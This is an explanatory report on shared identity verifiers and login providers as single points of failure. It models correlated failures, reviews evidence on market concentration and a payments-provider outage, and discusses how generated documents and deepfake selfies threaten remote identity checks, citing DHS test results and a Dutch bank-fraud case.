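# Shared identity and AI verification systems as single points of failure

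## What a shared verifier is and why services use one

A shared verifier is an organisation or system that checks identities, ages or sign-ins for many otherwise unrelated services. A bank and a state benefits office may both send their applicants to the same company, which examines a driving licence and a selfie and reports whether the applicant passed. The bank opens an account and the benefits office pays a claim based on that report. Technical standards call a service that relies on a verifier in this way a "relying party".

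Verifiers do two jobs that are easy to confuse. Identity proofing establishes, usually once, that a claimed identity is real and belongs to the person claiming it. Authentication confirms at each later sign-in only that the person holds an existing account. Login.gov, the sign-in system the US General Services Administration (GSA) runs for federal agencies, offers the two separately. According to GSA's *Login.gov Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), an agency that takes only authentication gets no link to a real-life identity. It learns that a returning visitor is the same person who signed in before.

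### Opening an account by phone

Suppose a woman opens a bank account on her phone, and the bank's app passes her to an outside verifier's software. *Identity Proofing Overview*, part of a standard published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes this as "remote unattended" proofing, meaning that the process is fully automated and the verifier controls neither the place nor the device. Every image therefore reaches the verifier through a device controlled by the person being checked.

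The user starts by photographing her driving licence. Software then typically reads the printed text, compares the layout with a stored template for that type of document, looks for security features such as holograms and microprinting, and checks the image for signs of editing (Vaidya and Awasthi, 2025, *Zero-to-One IDV*).

The user then takes a selfie, which the verifier tests in two ways. A face match compares it with the portrait on the licence and produces a similarity score. A liveness check tests whether a live person, rather than a picture or recording, is in front of the camera, either by asking her to do something such as turn her head or by analysing the image for odd textures and reflections. The verifier needs both tests because a stolen photograph of the licence's real owner would pass the face match.

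The verifier also checks her details against outside databases. NIST accepts "authoritative" sources, which are the issuer of the document, such as a state motor vehicle department, or a body with direct access to the issuer's records. It also accepts "credible" sources, which are overseen by a regulator and hold data traceable to an issuer or correlated from several places. A match shows that a person with this name, birth date and licence number exists, but not that she is that person, because a thief with a complete set of stolen details would also match. Many verifiers also calculate a risk score from signals such as the phone's characteristics, the network address and the number of recent attempts.

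Somebody has to decide what score counts as a pass. A lenient threshold lets in more impostors (false acceptances), and a strict one turns away more honest people (false refusals). Burris (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jordan Burris*, told a House subcommittee that in some of the riskiest groups, models from Socure, a large American verifier, catch up to 99% of fraud while verifying as many as 98% of legitimate applicants. Even these figures, which are the vendor's own best cases, leave two in every hundred honest applicants without a pass.

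The bank gets back much less information than the verifier received. According to *xChk* (2026), identity companies such as Persona, Jumio and Onfido return true-or-false flags or reports. Login.gov, whose arrangement is unusually well documented, receives a transaction number, a pass/fail indicator, the date and time, and some codes from its outside checkers. The agency using Login.gov can receive the applicant's name, address, birth date and Social Security number, but GSA does not pass on the licence image or the selfie, so a benefits officer who doubts an approval has no photo to check.

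### Signing in through an outside provider

Some weeks later the same woman visits a budgeting website and presses "Sign in with Google". *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes what happens next. The website redirects her browser to the login provider, where she authenticates with a password or a stronger method. The provider produces a signed message confirming that she has authenticated, her browser carries the message back to the website, and the website lets her in.

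That signed message is an assertion, which the website has to check. NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs* explains that before anyone can sign in, the website and the provider exchange identifiers and cryptographic keys, under an agreement about what the provider will send. The provider signs each assertion with a private key, and the website tests the signature with the matching public key, which it often fetches from an address the provider controls. A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's private key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the provider checked the right person or checked her carefully.

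The website usually gets little information about how the user was checked. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) points out that a site using Google's login cannot determine whether the user typed a password, entered a code from a text message or used a passkey (a cryptographic credential that replaces the password and resists phishing). The site accepts all of these methods equally, although they differ greatly in strength.

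Often an identity broker sits between the website and login providers such as Google and Apple, so that the website's developers need only one connection. *OrionLink* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this changes the login flow. The broker acts as the website when dealing with Google, receives and checks Google's assertion, and then issues its own. The website checks the broker's signature and trusts that the broker received a valid assertion from Google.

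NIST requires a verifier to share its documented procedures with the services that use it, so a service can study how the checks are supposed to work. But those procedures don't help the service judge whether a particular pass was correct.

### Why services share

Much of the demand for shared verifiers comes from legal requirements. Know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering rules require banks to verify who their customers are, and at least 27 US states have passed laws requiring age checks for online adult content, according to Krebs on Security's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026). The firms that must carry out these checks may never have had to recognise a forged licence. Financial institutions commonly use specialist companies for the work, and *interID* (2026) notes that they trust the results those companies return. Adult websites also use outside verifiers.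 *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) examined 154 busy sites as they appeared from four European countries. Only six of the 69 sites that checked ages in the United Kingdom ran their own system, and none of the 38 that checked ages in France did.

Services also share a verifier to save money. A verifier has to maintain templates for many kinds of document, train and retrain its face and fraud models, and keep up with new forgeries. Most of that expense is the same whether it performs a thousand checks or a billion, so the cost of each check falls as more customers share it. How far it falls is hard to establish from public evidence. GAO's *Identity Verification* (2025), which compared Login.gov with its commercial rivals for Congress, could not compare prices directly because the private vendors declined to share detailed ones. It did find that federal agencies had spent about $209 million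 on commercial products between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, against $32.5 million on Login.gov. Besides saving money, a shared system relieves each agency of maintenance and security oversight.

Convenience matters most for sign-ins. A visitor who already has a Google or Apple account does not have to invent another password, and the website has one less password to store and risk losing. Brokers also make things easier for developers, who can add a new login provider without changing their own code.

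Services also use a shared verifier because it can see fraud across many organisations, which a service acting alone cannot do at any price. Burris describes one ring that carried out 38,241 transactions across 465 organisations in 30 industries within 90 days. That averages about 82 per organisation, or slightly less than one a day, which a large bank would have trouble picking out from ordinary traffic. A verifier that serves many of the targets can see the same phone numbers and devices recur. In another of his cases, a single fabricated phone number appeared in 987 applications, tied to 207 invented identities in 25 states, within a month. Burris has a product to sell, and his examples may be the most striking that Socure could find, but a pattern spread thinly over hundreds of organisations is still visible only to someone who can see many of them at once. Dividing the work among more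 verifiers would mean losing some of that view.

### How concentrated the market is

Most of the available figures on identity proofing come from the companies that provide it. Socure counts more than 3,000 customers, including 18 of the 20 largest US banks and over 150 public bodies, and Socure (2026) reports more than 5 billion identity verifications in 2025. Its competitor ID.me has over 148 million users and serves 20 federal agencies, 45 state agencies and more than 600 consumer brands, according to *Secure, Seamless, Inclusive*, Paravision's account of its work as a supplier to ID.me. A provider can operate at a large scale with a small staff. An industry analyst quoted by Krebs on Security estimates that IDScan.net, with about 120 employees, performs some 22 million scans a month for roughly 4,000 customers. In 2026, thieves took scans of more than 153 million driving licences from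 the company.

Customer counts like these are a poor measure of market share. A bank that buys one fraud score for one product counts the same as a bank that sends every applicant through the full process, and a company has an incentive to count both. The data are better for age checks on adult websites, because outside researchers examined each site. Of the 69 sites that checked ages in the United Kingdom, 37 offered one provider and 31 offered another, with some offering several. In France, the same two providers appeared on 28 and 30 of the 38 sites, respectively. Few sites checked ages in Germany (seven) or Italy (four), but all of them used the same provider. *X-rated Compliance Theater*, which reports these figures, withholds the providers' names.

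Google is the leading login provider. Fang and colleagues report that more than 45,000 of the million most popular websites rely on Google, Apple, Microsoft, Facebook and other major providers. Bhardwaj and Sastry surveyed the top 100,000 sites and found Google on roughly 70–75% of the passkey-supporting sites that offered an outside login, with Microsoft on 15–18% and Apple on 8–12%. Their method somewhat overstates the leaders' shares because it counts a site as supporting passkeys if it offers login through Google, Apple, Microsoft or GitHub, so a site whose only outside login is Facebook's can drop out of the sample. The survey also records which login buttons appear on a page, not how many people use them or whether those people could log in another way. On the last point, NIST says that many services connect to only one provider.

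All of these figures count the company named on the contract and leave out its suppliers. Login.gov, which looks like an alternative to the commercial verifiers, sends applicants' details to LexisNexis and Socure, as well as to the State Department for passports and the motor vehicle administrators' association for licences. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that LexisNexis had won $218 million in Login.gov awards, a month after a $163 million contract on which Socure is a subcontractor. Any survey would count a bank that hires Socure and an agency that uses Login.gov as customers of different verifiers, although a fault in one Socure model might affect both. ID.me gets its face matching from Paravision and has named iProov as its supplier of liveness checks. Any other verifier that buys from either firm shares that component with ID.me, and its customers may not know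 this.

Previous research had also missed brokers, which *Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (Innocenti et al., 2025) found on 25% of websites with single sign-on. Earlier studies would have counted such a site as dependent on Google or Apple and overlooked the intermediary whose assertion the site accepts. The published figures therefore probably overstate how heavily some customers depend on a given vendor and understate how many vendors depend on the same components.

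### Four ways to fail

A shared verifier can let its services down in four ways, and they differ sharply in how visible they are from the service's side.

An attacker can fool the verifier by showing the camera a fake face or document (a presentation attack) or by feeding false images into the software in place of the camera's signal (an injection attack). The bank then receives an approval identical to those for genuine applicants. It may find out only months later, when a loan goes unpaid or the real owner of the identity complains, and even then one bad account looks like everyday fraud. Someone would have to compare losses across several of the verifier's customers to recognise a weakness in the verifier itself.

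Thieves may steal the verifier's records, including licence scans, selfies, addresses and Social Security numbers. Nothing changes in the service's own systems and the checks keep working, so the service depends on the verifier, the police or a journalist to tell it about the theft.

An attacker may forge the verifier's approvals, for instance by stealing the key that signs them. The attacker then doesn't need to deceive a camera or guess a password, because the service checks the signature and finds it valid. The strongest evidence of the forgery is a sign-in at the service with no matching entry in the verifier's log, but the service does not hold that log. The only clue the service can find on its own is strange behaviour in the account after the sign-in.

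The verifier may also stop working. This is the only failure that a service can count on noticing promptly by itself, since sign-ins fail and customers complain within minutes. A partial breakdown is harder to recognize. If a faulty update makes the verifier refuse too many honest applicants, the service still receives well-formed responses, with more refusals among them. A service that tracks its pass rate would see it fall, but the rate would also fall if the verifier were correctly blocking a wave of attempted fraud.

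## How sharing a verifier changes the odds and size of loss

Sharing a verifier can make failures rarer but the worst failure far larger. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends mostly on how much more reliable the shared verifier is and how quickly harm grows when many services fail together. A small model with invented failure rates illustrates this tradeoff.

### One hundred services

Suppose 100 services each run their own verifier, and each verifier has a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year, independently of the others. On average, five verifiers fail each year, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. In roughly three years out of four, between three and seven fail. The chance that all 100 fail in the same year is 0.05^100, or about 8 × 10^-131.

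Suppose all 100 services hire one specialist instead. It has better staff and sees fraud across all its customers, so its chance of failing is only 1% a year. The average number of failures falls from five a year to one, but in 99 years out of 100 no service fails, and in the remaining year all 100 fail at once. The standard deviation is about 9.9 failures a year.

A bank that looks only at its own risk should take the specialist, since 1% is better than 5%. The bank's own odds are the same whether the other 99 fail in the same year or in different ones. The clustering matters only to someone who bears the combined loss, such as an insurer, a regulator or the public.

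If total harm is proportional to the number of failures, sharing cuts it to a fifth. But sharing more than triples the expected harm if harm grows with the square of the number failing at once, as happens when each failing service suffers in proportion to how many others are failing with it. The expected square of the number of failures equals the variance plus the square of the average. For separate verifiers, that is 4.75 + 25, or about 30 units of harm a year. For the shared verifier, it is 1% of 100², or 100 units. The shared verifier would have to fail less than about 0.3% of the time to cause less harm than the separate ones, which would make it nearly 17 times as reliable as each of them.

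The assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of failures is fairly steep. With the shared verifier at 1%, the two arrangements have equal expected harm when harm grows as roughly the 1.6th power of the number of failures, so that doubling the failures about triples the harm.

### When harm grows faster than the count

Harm grows faster than the number of failing services when those services compete for the same help. A benefits office whose verifier stops working can send people to a counter, and a bank can have staff examine documents by hand, but both have planned for only a few such cases. If every service needs extra reviewers in the same week, there won't be enough. Sharing a verifier also takes away customers' alternatives. Someone wrongly refused by one bank can normally try another, but that doesn't help if both banks use the same verifier. One failure can also cause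 another, as when a criminal opens a bank account under a false name and then uses the bank's statements as evidence of identity elsewhere.

In much ordinary fraud, the total loss grows no faster than the number of firms or people exposed. A bank that lends $5,000 to an invented person loses $5,000 whether or not its competitors made the same mistake. Harm can even grow more slowly than the number exposed, because a gang can empty only so many accounts in a week, and exposing more accounts may then add little harm. Stolen records also overlap. If a woman used the same verifier for her bank and her benefits claim, a second copy of her licence scan adds little to what the thieves already have. Being breached alongside others can also limit the damage to a firm's reputation. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) points out that the public may react worse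 to a breach when a firm is the first or only one in its industry to suffer it.

So the square rule is most plausible for outages and mass refusals, where people need a substitute immediately, and least plausible for fraud spread thinly across many lenders. Using a single exponent for all four kinds of failure would be wrong for most of them.

### Separate contracts, shared components

The calculation for separate verifiers assumed that they fail independently. This is optimistic when rival verifiers buy face matching or liveness checks from the same supplier. Reliability engineers call the problem common-cause failure, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* describes it as several failures with a shared cause. It defeats redundancy, just as a spare pump doesn't help if the same flood stops both pumps. The nuclear industry did much of the early work on the problem, starting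 with guidance in the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to estimate the effect of shared failures. It splits each component's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that make every component fail at once, and the rest comes from causes that make only one component fail. With p at 5% and β at 10%, each of the 100 verifiers has a 4.5% chance of failing by itself, and all of them have a 0.5% chance of failing together.

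The average number of failures stays at about five, so a regulator watching the yearly count would notice nothing unusual, but expected harm under the square rule rises from 30 units to about 74. If β reaches roughly 16%, the nominally separate verifiers cause as much expected harm as the single shared one, and they still produce five times as many failures on average.

| Arrangement for 100 services | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance that all fail | Expected harm if it grows with the square |
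|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent verifiers, each failing 5% of the time | 5 | 2.2 | practically none | 30 |
| 100 verifiers, with 10% of failures from a shared component | 5 | 7.0 | 0.5% | 74 |
| One shared verifier, failing 1% of the time | 1 | 9.9 | 1% | 100 |
| Four independent verifiers with 25 services each, each failing 1% of the time | 1 | 5.0 | 1 in 100 million | 26 |

The four-verifier case does best here. It keeps the specialist's low average, and its expected harm under the square rule is slightly below that of 100 independent verifiers. This assumes that each of the four firms is as reliable as one large firm would be, which economies of scale make doubtful, and that they share no important supplier. Still, the result suggests that the size of the largest group that can fail together matters more than the number of contracts.

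β is hard to estimate for real systems. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for industrial equipment, engineers estimate it by scoring a checklist of questions about design and operation. Doing the same for identity checks would first require each verifier's list of suppliers, which customers often don't have. The model also assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. But a flaw in a face-matching model that 30 of the 100 verifiers use would affect only those 30, and perhaps not equally if they set different thresholds.

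### What attracts an attacker

Attackers choose their targets, and the number of services that rely on a verifier affects whether attacking it is worth the effort. The discussion so far has left this out by treating failures as random.

Suppose a gang must spend a fixed sum F to develop a method that fools a verifier, and then earns a net gain g at each service where it uses the method. The attack is profitable at N services if N × g exceeds F. If F is $50,000 and g is $2,000, the gang breaks even at 25 services. It would lose $48,000 if the verifier had only one customer, but make $150,000 if the verifier had 100 customers and the gang used the method at all of them.

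This undermines the model's 1% figure, because the probability of failure now depends on how many services share the verifier. Böhme and colleagues distinguish opportunistic attackers, who standardise a technique and try it on everyone, from targeted attackers, who tailor their method to one valuable victim. The researchers consider probabilities reasonable for modelling opportunistic attacks, and recommend worst-case analysis or game theory for targeted ones. A shared verifier gives a gang reason to combine the two approaches by tailoring a method to the verification company and then using it on all of that company's customers.

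The verifier also has economies of scale. To make the attack unprofitable at 100 services, it must push the gang's cost above $200,000, four times the figure assumed here. That would be hard for a single bank's security team, but 100 banks paying $10,000 each would give the verifier $1 million to spend on it. The result depends on how much harder that money makes the attack. In a worked example by Böhme and colleagues, a second unit of security spending halves the probability of a loss. If each further unit did the same, a verifier that started at 5% would need only four more to get close to the 0.3% that the square rule requires. It would pay for each improvement once, while 100 separate verifiers would each have to pay for their own. But the halving is an assumption chosen to keep the algebra easy, and we shouldn't expect real defences to keep halving the risk with each unit.

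A weakness in the shared verifier also needs to be fixed only once. If the verifier detects the gang's method after ten services, the gang has earned $20,000 after spending $50,000, and one update protects the other 90. If separate verifiers had the same weakness, each operator would have to learn of it and install a fix. Quick detection can therefore deter an attack even when the verifier's checks are beatable. The gang's obvious response is to attack many services at once, before anyone discovers the false approvals. The repair advantage is much greater for faults that are easy to notice.

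Someone also has to check that the verifier is spending the money well, but each customer has an incentive to leave that work to the others. Böhme and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two connected firms that each choose whether to spend little or more on security. When the connection between them is as strong as possible, both end with a payoff of −1 if both spend little, and −0.75 if both spend more. If only one spends more, it ends at −1.5 and the other at −0.5. Each firm does better by spending little whatever the other does, so both spend little, even though both would be better off if both spent more. Customers deciding whether to audit a shared verifier face a similar choice. How much this matters in practice is an open question, because Böhme and colleagues could not find any measurement of the effect in a real network.

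### The argument from software monopoly

The best-known warning about shared technology predates most online identity checks. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance of personal computing endangered society. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread quickly because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws.

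Their central distinction is between redundancy and diversity, and it makes the same point as the beta-factor argument without the algebra. Redundancy means having spares, which works well against random faults but does little against an attack that exploits a flaw in every spare. For such attacks they recommended diversity, which means using different kinds of system, much as a farmer plants more than one crop.

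The report also offers a version of the square rule based on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the value of a two-way communication network grows with the square of its number of users. It adds that hostile communications have negative value. Geer and colleagues concede that such laws are probably not accurate. They are even less reliable as a guide to shared verifiers, because a bank and an adult website that use the same age check do not normally communicate. A square rule might still hold for shared verifiers, but through other mechanisms, such as a shortage of manual reviewers.

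However, *CyberInsecurity* also argued that society could protect unique, valuable targets, because everyone knows where they are and can concentrate people and money around them. It saw the danger at the edges of the network, where millions of untrained users ran identical machines. A verifier's own servers look more like a protected core, with specialist staff and one place to install a fix. On this reading, the monoculture argument gives more reason to worry about a hidden common supplier, such as the maker of a face-matching model that many verifiers license and build into their own systems, than about a large verifier as such.

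The publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust case, although the report's introduction says the authors reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consultancy @Stake after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to better resist worms and viruses, and Geer felt vindicated. The change also suggests that a dominant supplier can introduce some variety inside its own product without giving up any customers, a remedy his report had not pressed for.

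### Correlated losses and insurance

Insurers have a direct interest in whether losses occur together. In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) distinguished internal correlation, the tendency of systems within one firm to fail at the same time, from global correlation, the tendency of systems at independent firms to do so. A dishonest employee can damage many systems at one company and none elsewhere, so internal correlation is high and global correlation is low. Worms can cause high correlation of both kinds.

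A shared verifier creates correlation both within a firm (internal) and across firms (global). If a bank uses it for savings accounts, loans and credit cards, all three fail together, and the bank can see that risk and plan for it. The bank cannot see its correlation with the other 99 services. Böhme and Kataria's *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006) explains that internal correlation affects whether a firm wants to buy insurance, while global correlation affects the premium the insurer must charge.

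The 100-service model shows why the premium would rise. An insurer covering 100 services with independent verifiers expects five claims a year, and enough money for 12 would cover its claims in more than 99.8% of years. If the services share a verifier, the insurer expects an average of only one claim a year. But to be equally safe it must be able to pay 100, because about one year in 100, all the services claim at once. It has to hold that capital every year, and customers cover the cost through their premiums.

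Before 2006, evidence of how strong the correlation is in practice was largely anecdotal. Böhme and Kataria estimated rough ranges for both kinds of correlation using attack records from honeynets, which are networks of decoy computers that log attempts to break in. They then simulated which combinations would let an insurance market survive. But the decoys only record attacks, and two sites can receive the same attack without both suffering a loss. The data also come from an era of worms, which have to infect each victim separately, whereas the failure of a shared verifier reaches every customer at once.

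Reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) had a similar worry, based on less data. According to Böhme and colleagues, market participants took how few cyber claims there were in the 1990s as a sign that risk was building up. Reinsurers then stopped covering cyber risk in the early 2000s because they feared a "cyber hurricane".

Later loss data look less extreme. Böhme and colleagues review a 2015 study of 994 incidents in which Biener, Eling and Wirfs found a median loss of $1.9 million and a mean of $40.5 million. A few enormous losses pulled up the mean, but very large losses were still less prominent than among other operational losses, such as ordinary fraud and accidents. Woods and Böhme likewise conclude in *SoK*, a review of attempts to quantify cyber risk, that neither typical nor extreme losses from cyber harms are exceptional.

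These results are a useful check on talk of catastrophe, but they don't settle how sharing a verifier changes losses, because they mostly describe how much an incident costs the firm that suffers it. The model concerns how many firms suffer an incident at the same time. Moderate losses at 100 firms can add up to a serious event even if no single firm's loss looks unusual.

### An attack on a provider shared by banks

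The best direct test comes from payments. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (2023), Federal Reserve Board economists Kotidis and Schreft studied a real attack lasting several days on a company that ran core systems for more than 50 banks and other institutions. The company was not an identity verifier, and Kotidis and Schreft do not disclose its name or the dates of the attack. When the company discovered the intrusion, it took its systems offline, which cut its customers' usual connection to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transferring money between banks.

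Kotidis and Schreft had a confidential list of the company's customers and a record of every Fedwire payment. They measured how each bank's payments changed from the same weekday a week earlier, then compared the change at customer banks with the change at other banks. For their preferred estimates, they made this comparison among payments to the same recipient on the same day, so that they would not mistake a quiet day at the recipient for an effect of the attack.

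On the first day, customer banks sent 33% fewer payments than the comparison implied, and 46% less by value. By the middle of the episode the shortfalls had shrunk to 13% and 20%, and on the last day they were 11% and 18%. The raw fall was much steeper, with customers' total payments on the first day down 81% in number and 72% in value from the week before.

The attack hit all the customers at once, as the model predicts, but few failed completely. Fedwire has slower routes, including a web page and a telephone line that usually takes no more than three transactions per call. Banks needed prior authorisation to use these routes, and tokens and keywords to prove who they were. On a normal day 93% of the affected banks sent at least one payment, and on the first day of the attack 74% still did. They saved larger payments for the afternoon and evening, and the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open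 late.

Damage to the payment system as a whole was small. The customers normally sent only 0.7% of Fedwire's value, because the largest American banks connect directly and ten banks account for 60% of all payments. Losing 46% of that 0.7% disrupted about 0.32% of the total. Without backup routes the whole 0.7% would have stopped, hence the conclusion that emergency measures cut the damage by more than half. That conclusion depends on the 46% figure, which is a statistical estimate. With the raw fall of 72%, the disruption would be nearer 0.5% and the backups would look less effective.

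The harm also reached banks that had never hired the company. About 60% of the banks receiving payments normally got some of their money from the company's customers, on average 15% of the total. A 1% increase in this exposure was associated with a 0.7% decrease in incoming payments on the first day. Small banks with little in reserve became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve, some larger ones borrowed from other lenders, and the largest drew on their own reserves. These banks kept their own payments going, partly by sending more in the evenings, so the shortage did not spread to the banks they paid.

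This spillover gives some support to the idea that harm can grow faster than the number of customers hit, but one attack of one size can't show how much faster. It does show that the growth in harm depends on backup routes and on a central bank willing to lend, neither of which a website has when its identity check goes down. The attack also caused an outage, so banks knew the usual route had failed and switched to the telephone. They would have no similar prompt to stop accepting false approvals.

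The evidence on repair is mixed, because one company's repair work helped many banks, as in the model, but they had to wait in a queue for it. No customer regained normal service until late in the episode. By the end of the second-to-last day, 8% had it back and another 30% were reconnecting. Restoring those banks cut the estimated disruption on the final day from 0.33% of Fedwire's value to 0.12%.

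None of the banks had a backup provider. The services came in expensive bundles, competing systems did not work together, and switching between them was too complicated to attempt in an emergency. Kotidis and Schreft add that high switching costs weaken a provider's incentive to improve its security, because dissatisfied customers are unlikely to leave. Size may have helped some banks cope. The 2023 version of the study found that a bank's size made a negligible difference to how many payments it sent, but the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Kotidis and Schreft 2025) reports that large banks performed better.

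### What the model leaves out

The model treats every service and every failure as the same size, but a simple count can be misleading. When more than 50 institutions on Fedwire went down together, the outage affected less than 1% of the money. Losses to individuals also vary widely. In a consumer survey that Böhme and colleagues cite, only a third of people who suffered identity theft in online banking lost any money. Among that third, the average loss was €2,150, but the median was €630. A gang planning around an average gain of $2,000 per service could find that most services yield far less and a few yield far more.

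Timing is also missing, so an hour's outage on a quiet Sunday and a week's outage when benefits are due both count as one failure. Eisenbach, Lee and Kovner (2025) stress that attackers of the financial system choose both the target and the moment, and that some may want to cause as much disruption as possible. These attackers have no break-even point, so a verifier with many customers is attractive to them even when there is no money to be made.

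The biggest gap is that the 1% annual failure rate is hard to check. A shared verifier with that rate has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure. One with a 5% rate, which is no better than the verifiers it replaced, still has a 60% chance of doing so, and its customers would have little reason to suspect a problem. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 1% would take about 300 years without a failure, and the software, staff and attackers would change many times in that period. A hundred separate verifiers would together accumulate 300 years of operation in three years.

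## Generated documents and faces against remote identity checks

A laboratory can measure fairly quickly how often a verifier's checks accept a forgery, whereas confirming a failure rate of 1% a year would take centuries of operation. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs such laboratory tests on commercial products. In the 2025 round, one product stopped every attack it faced, while another accepted forged documents more often than genuine ones.

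Remote checks receive only what the applicant's device sends, and each check relies on a certain kind of image or recording being hard for someone to produce unless they are the right person or hold the right card. Generative models make many of those images and recordings easy to fake.

### Shown to the camera or fed in behind it

Standards classify attacks by how the false image reaches the system. A presentation attack shows the image to the camera, while an injection attack bypasses the camera. A generated face can be used in either, so the term "deepfake" describes the image's content, not the type of attack.

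Showing a fake to the camera leaves different evidence from injecting one in place of the camera's feed. A camera pointed at a screen or a sheet of paper records traces of the object, such as an edge, a pixel pattern or unnaturally flat light, and many liveness checks look for these. An injected image bypasses the camera, so it may have none of these traces. To detect it, the verifier needs evidence from the device that a physical camera is or isn't producing the stream, or signs of manipulation in the image itself.

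Test standards also treat presentation attacks and injection attacks separately. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard behind most liveness certificates, covers presentation attacks. CEN/TS 18099, a European specification published in 2024, covers injection attacks. A product can therefore hold a liveness certificate even if nobody has tested it against injected video.

### The document check

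A remote document check measures how closely a photograph matches what a genuine licence of that type should look like. This works only if anyone who can supply a convincing photograph has the card. Issuers make cards hard to copy by using polycarbonate, laser engraving and inks that glitter as the card moves, but a phone photo preserves only some of these features. A forger therefore needs only a convincing picture of a licence, which is much easier to produce than a convincing card.

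Image generators may not be very good at forging identity documents. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several families of publicly available models, starting from either a written description or an existing image. Vinogradov judged the output as a document examiner would, looking at texture, printing and security features. The models could imitate a document's general look but not its structural and forensic details, and Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries good enough to satisfy an expert.

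That conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The study uses illustrative examples instead of a measured sample, and it imitates a casual user who does no extra training of the model. Vinogradov also never submitted an image to a working verifier. An expert with time to examine ink texture is harder to fool than software that must judge one compressed photo within seconds. The models have also had most of a year to improve since the paper appeared.

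Criminals don't need a model to generate the whole document. Vinogradov examined public samples from underground sellers, including one that advertises "neural networks", and found that the sellers appear to insert new names and portraits into templates based on real documents. Most of this seems to be ordinary image editing, with a model perhaps generating a portrait, a signature or a background. Media reports describe images from one of these sellers passing checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies. If Vinogradov is right, document forgery is limited more by the supply of good templates than by the quality of image models, and scans stolen from a verifier would be excellent templates.

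Public training data has a related weakness. IDNet, one of the largest datasets for detecting forged documents, contains 837,060 images, but Vinogradov points out that its "genuine" examples are purely digital designs. A detector can learn layout and editing errors from them, but not how a real card's printing and materials look in a photograph. The problem may be smaller for commercial verifiers, which have real customer documents to train on.

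DHS's 2025 tests, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, give some idea of how commercial products perform. The department publishes results under aliases, and vendors that are happy with their scores can identify themselves. Seven companies entered document checkers. The forgeries came through a laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, the department's investigative arm. Thompson, who runs Microblink, the company with the best result, writes in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* that the genuine set contained more than 2,000 documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, and that the performance threshold was an error rate of 10%.

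Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven products missed the threshold for false acceptance. Microblink's product accepted 0.88% of the forged documents. The product that wrongly refused the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.79% of forged ones. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identifies it as the entry from Incode, another large vendor. A third product refused more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of forged ones, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a forged document as a genuine one.

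The gap between 0.88% and 13.79% grows when a forger can try again. If ten different forgeries each had an independent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 8% at the lower rate and 77% at the higher one. Real attempts are not independent, since a checker that catches one forgery will probably catch others made the same way, but the calculation shows why limiting repeated attempts is useful.

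Some failures do not involve forgery. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), an industry group's certification standard, separately counts attempts in which a system cannot capture the document and attempts in which it cannot extract the information it needs. A single "pass rate" would not distinguish poor photographs from suspected fraud.

The 2025 results also predate DHS's explicit tests of generated documents. The department announced in September 2026 that it would extend the programme to AI-generated IDs and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). A product that struggled with the earlier forgeries might do better or worse against generated ones, because the two kinds contain different mistakes.

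### The face match

A face match measures how alike two faces are, but the verifier needs to know whether the applicant is the rightful holder of the document. The similarity score indicates this only if the portrait shows the holder and the selfie shows the applicant, and in remote proofing the applicant supplies both pictures.

Suppose a forger puts his own portrait on a false licence and takes a real selfie. He passes the face match because both images show him, and he passes the liveness check because he is alive and in front of the camera. Both checks work correctly but don't detect the fraud, so only the document check and the database lookup can stop him.

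An impostor who has someone else's real licence only needs to fake the selfie, because the document and the database entry are both genuine. A generated selfie can be an imperfect likeness, since the match threshold allows for ageing, new haircuts and bad light. An image that blends two people's features can be similar enough to both of them to pass.

Prosecutors told an Amsterdam court that a man used this second approach to open 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* reports that he submitted doctored images of his own face along with real identity documents. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat and sent copies of their ID when asked.

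The bank discovered the fraud when one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man, and its investigation then uncovered the rest of the fraud. The defendant denied knowing about the deepfakes and said that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images. However, several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. Van Dijke (2026) reports in *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* that the court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison in June 2026.

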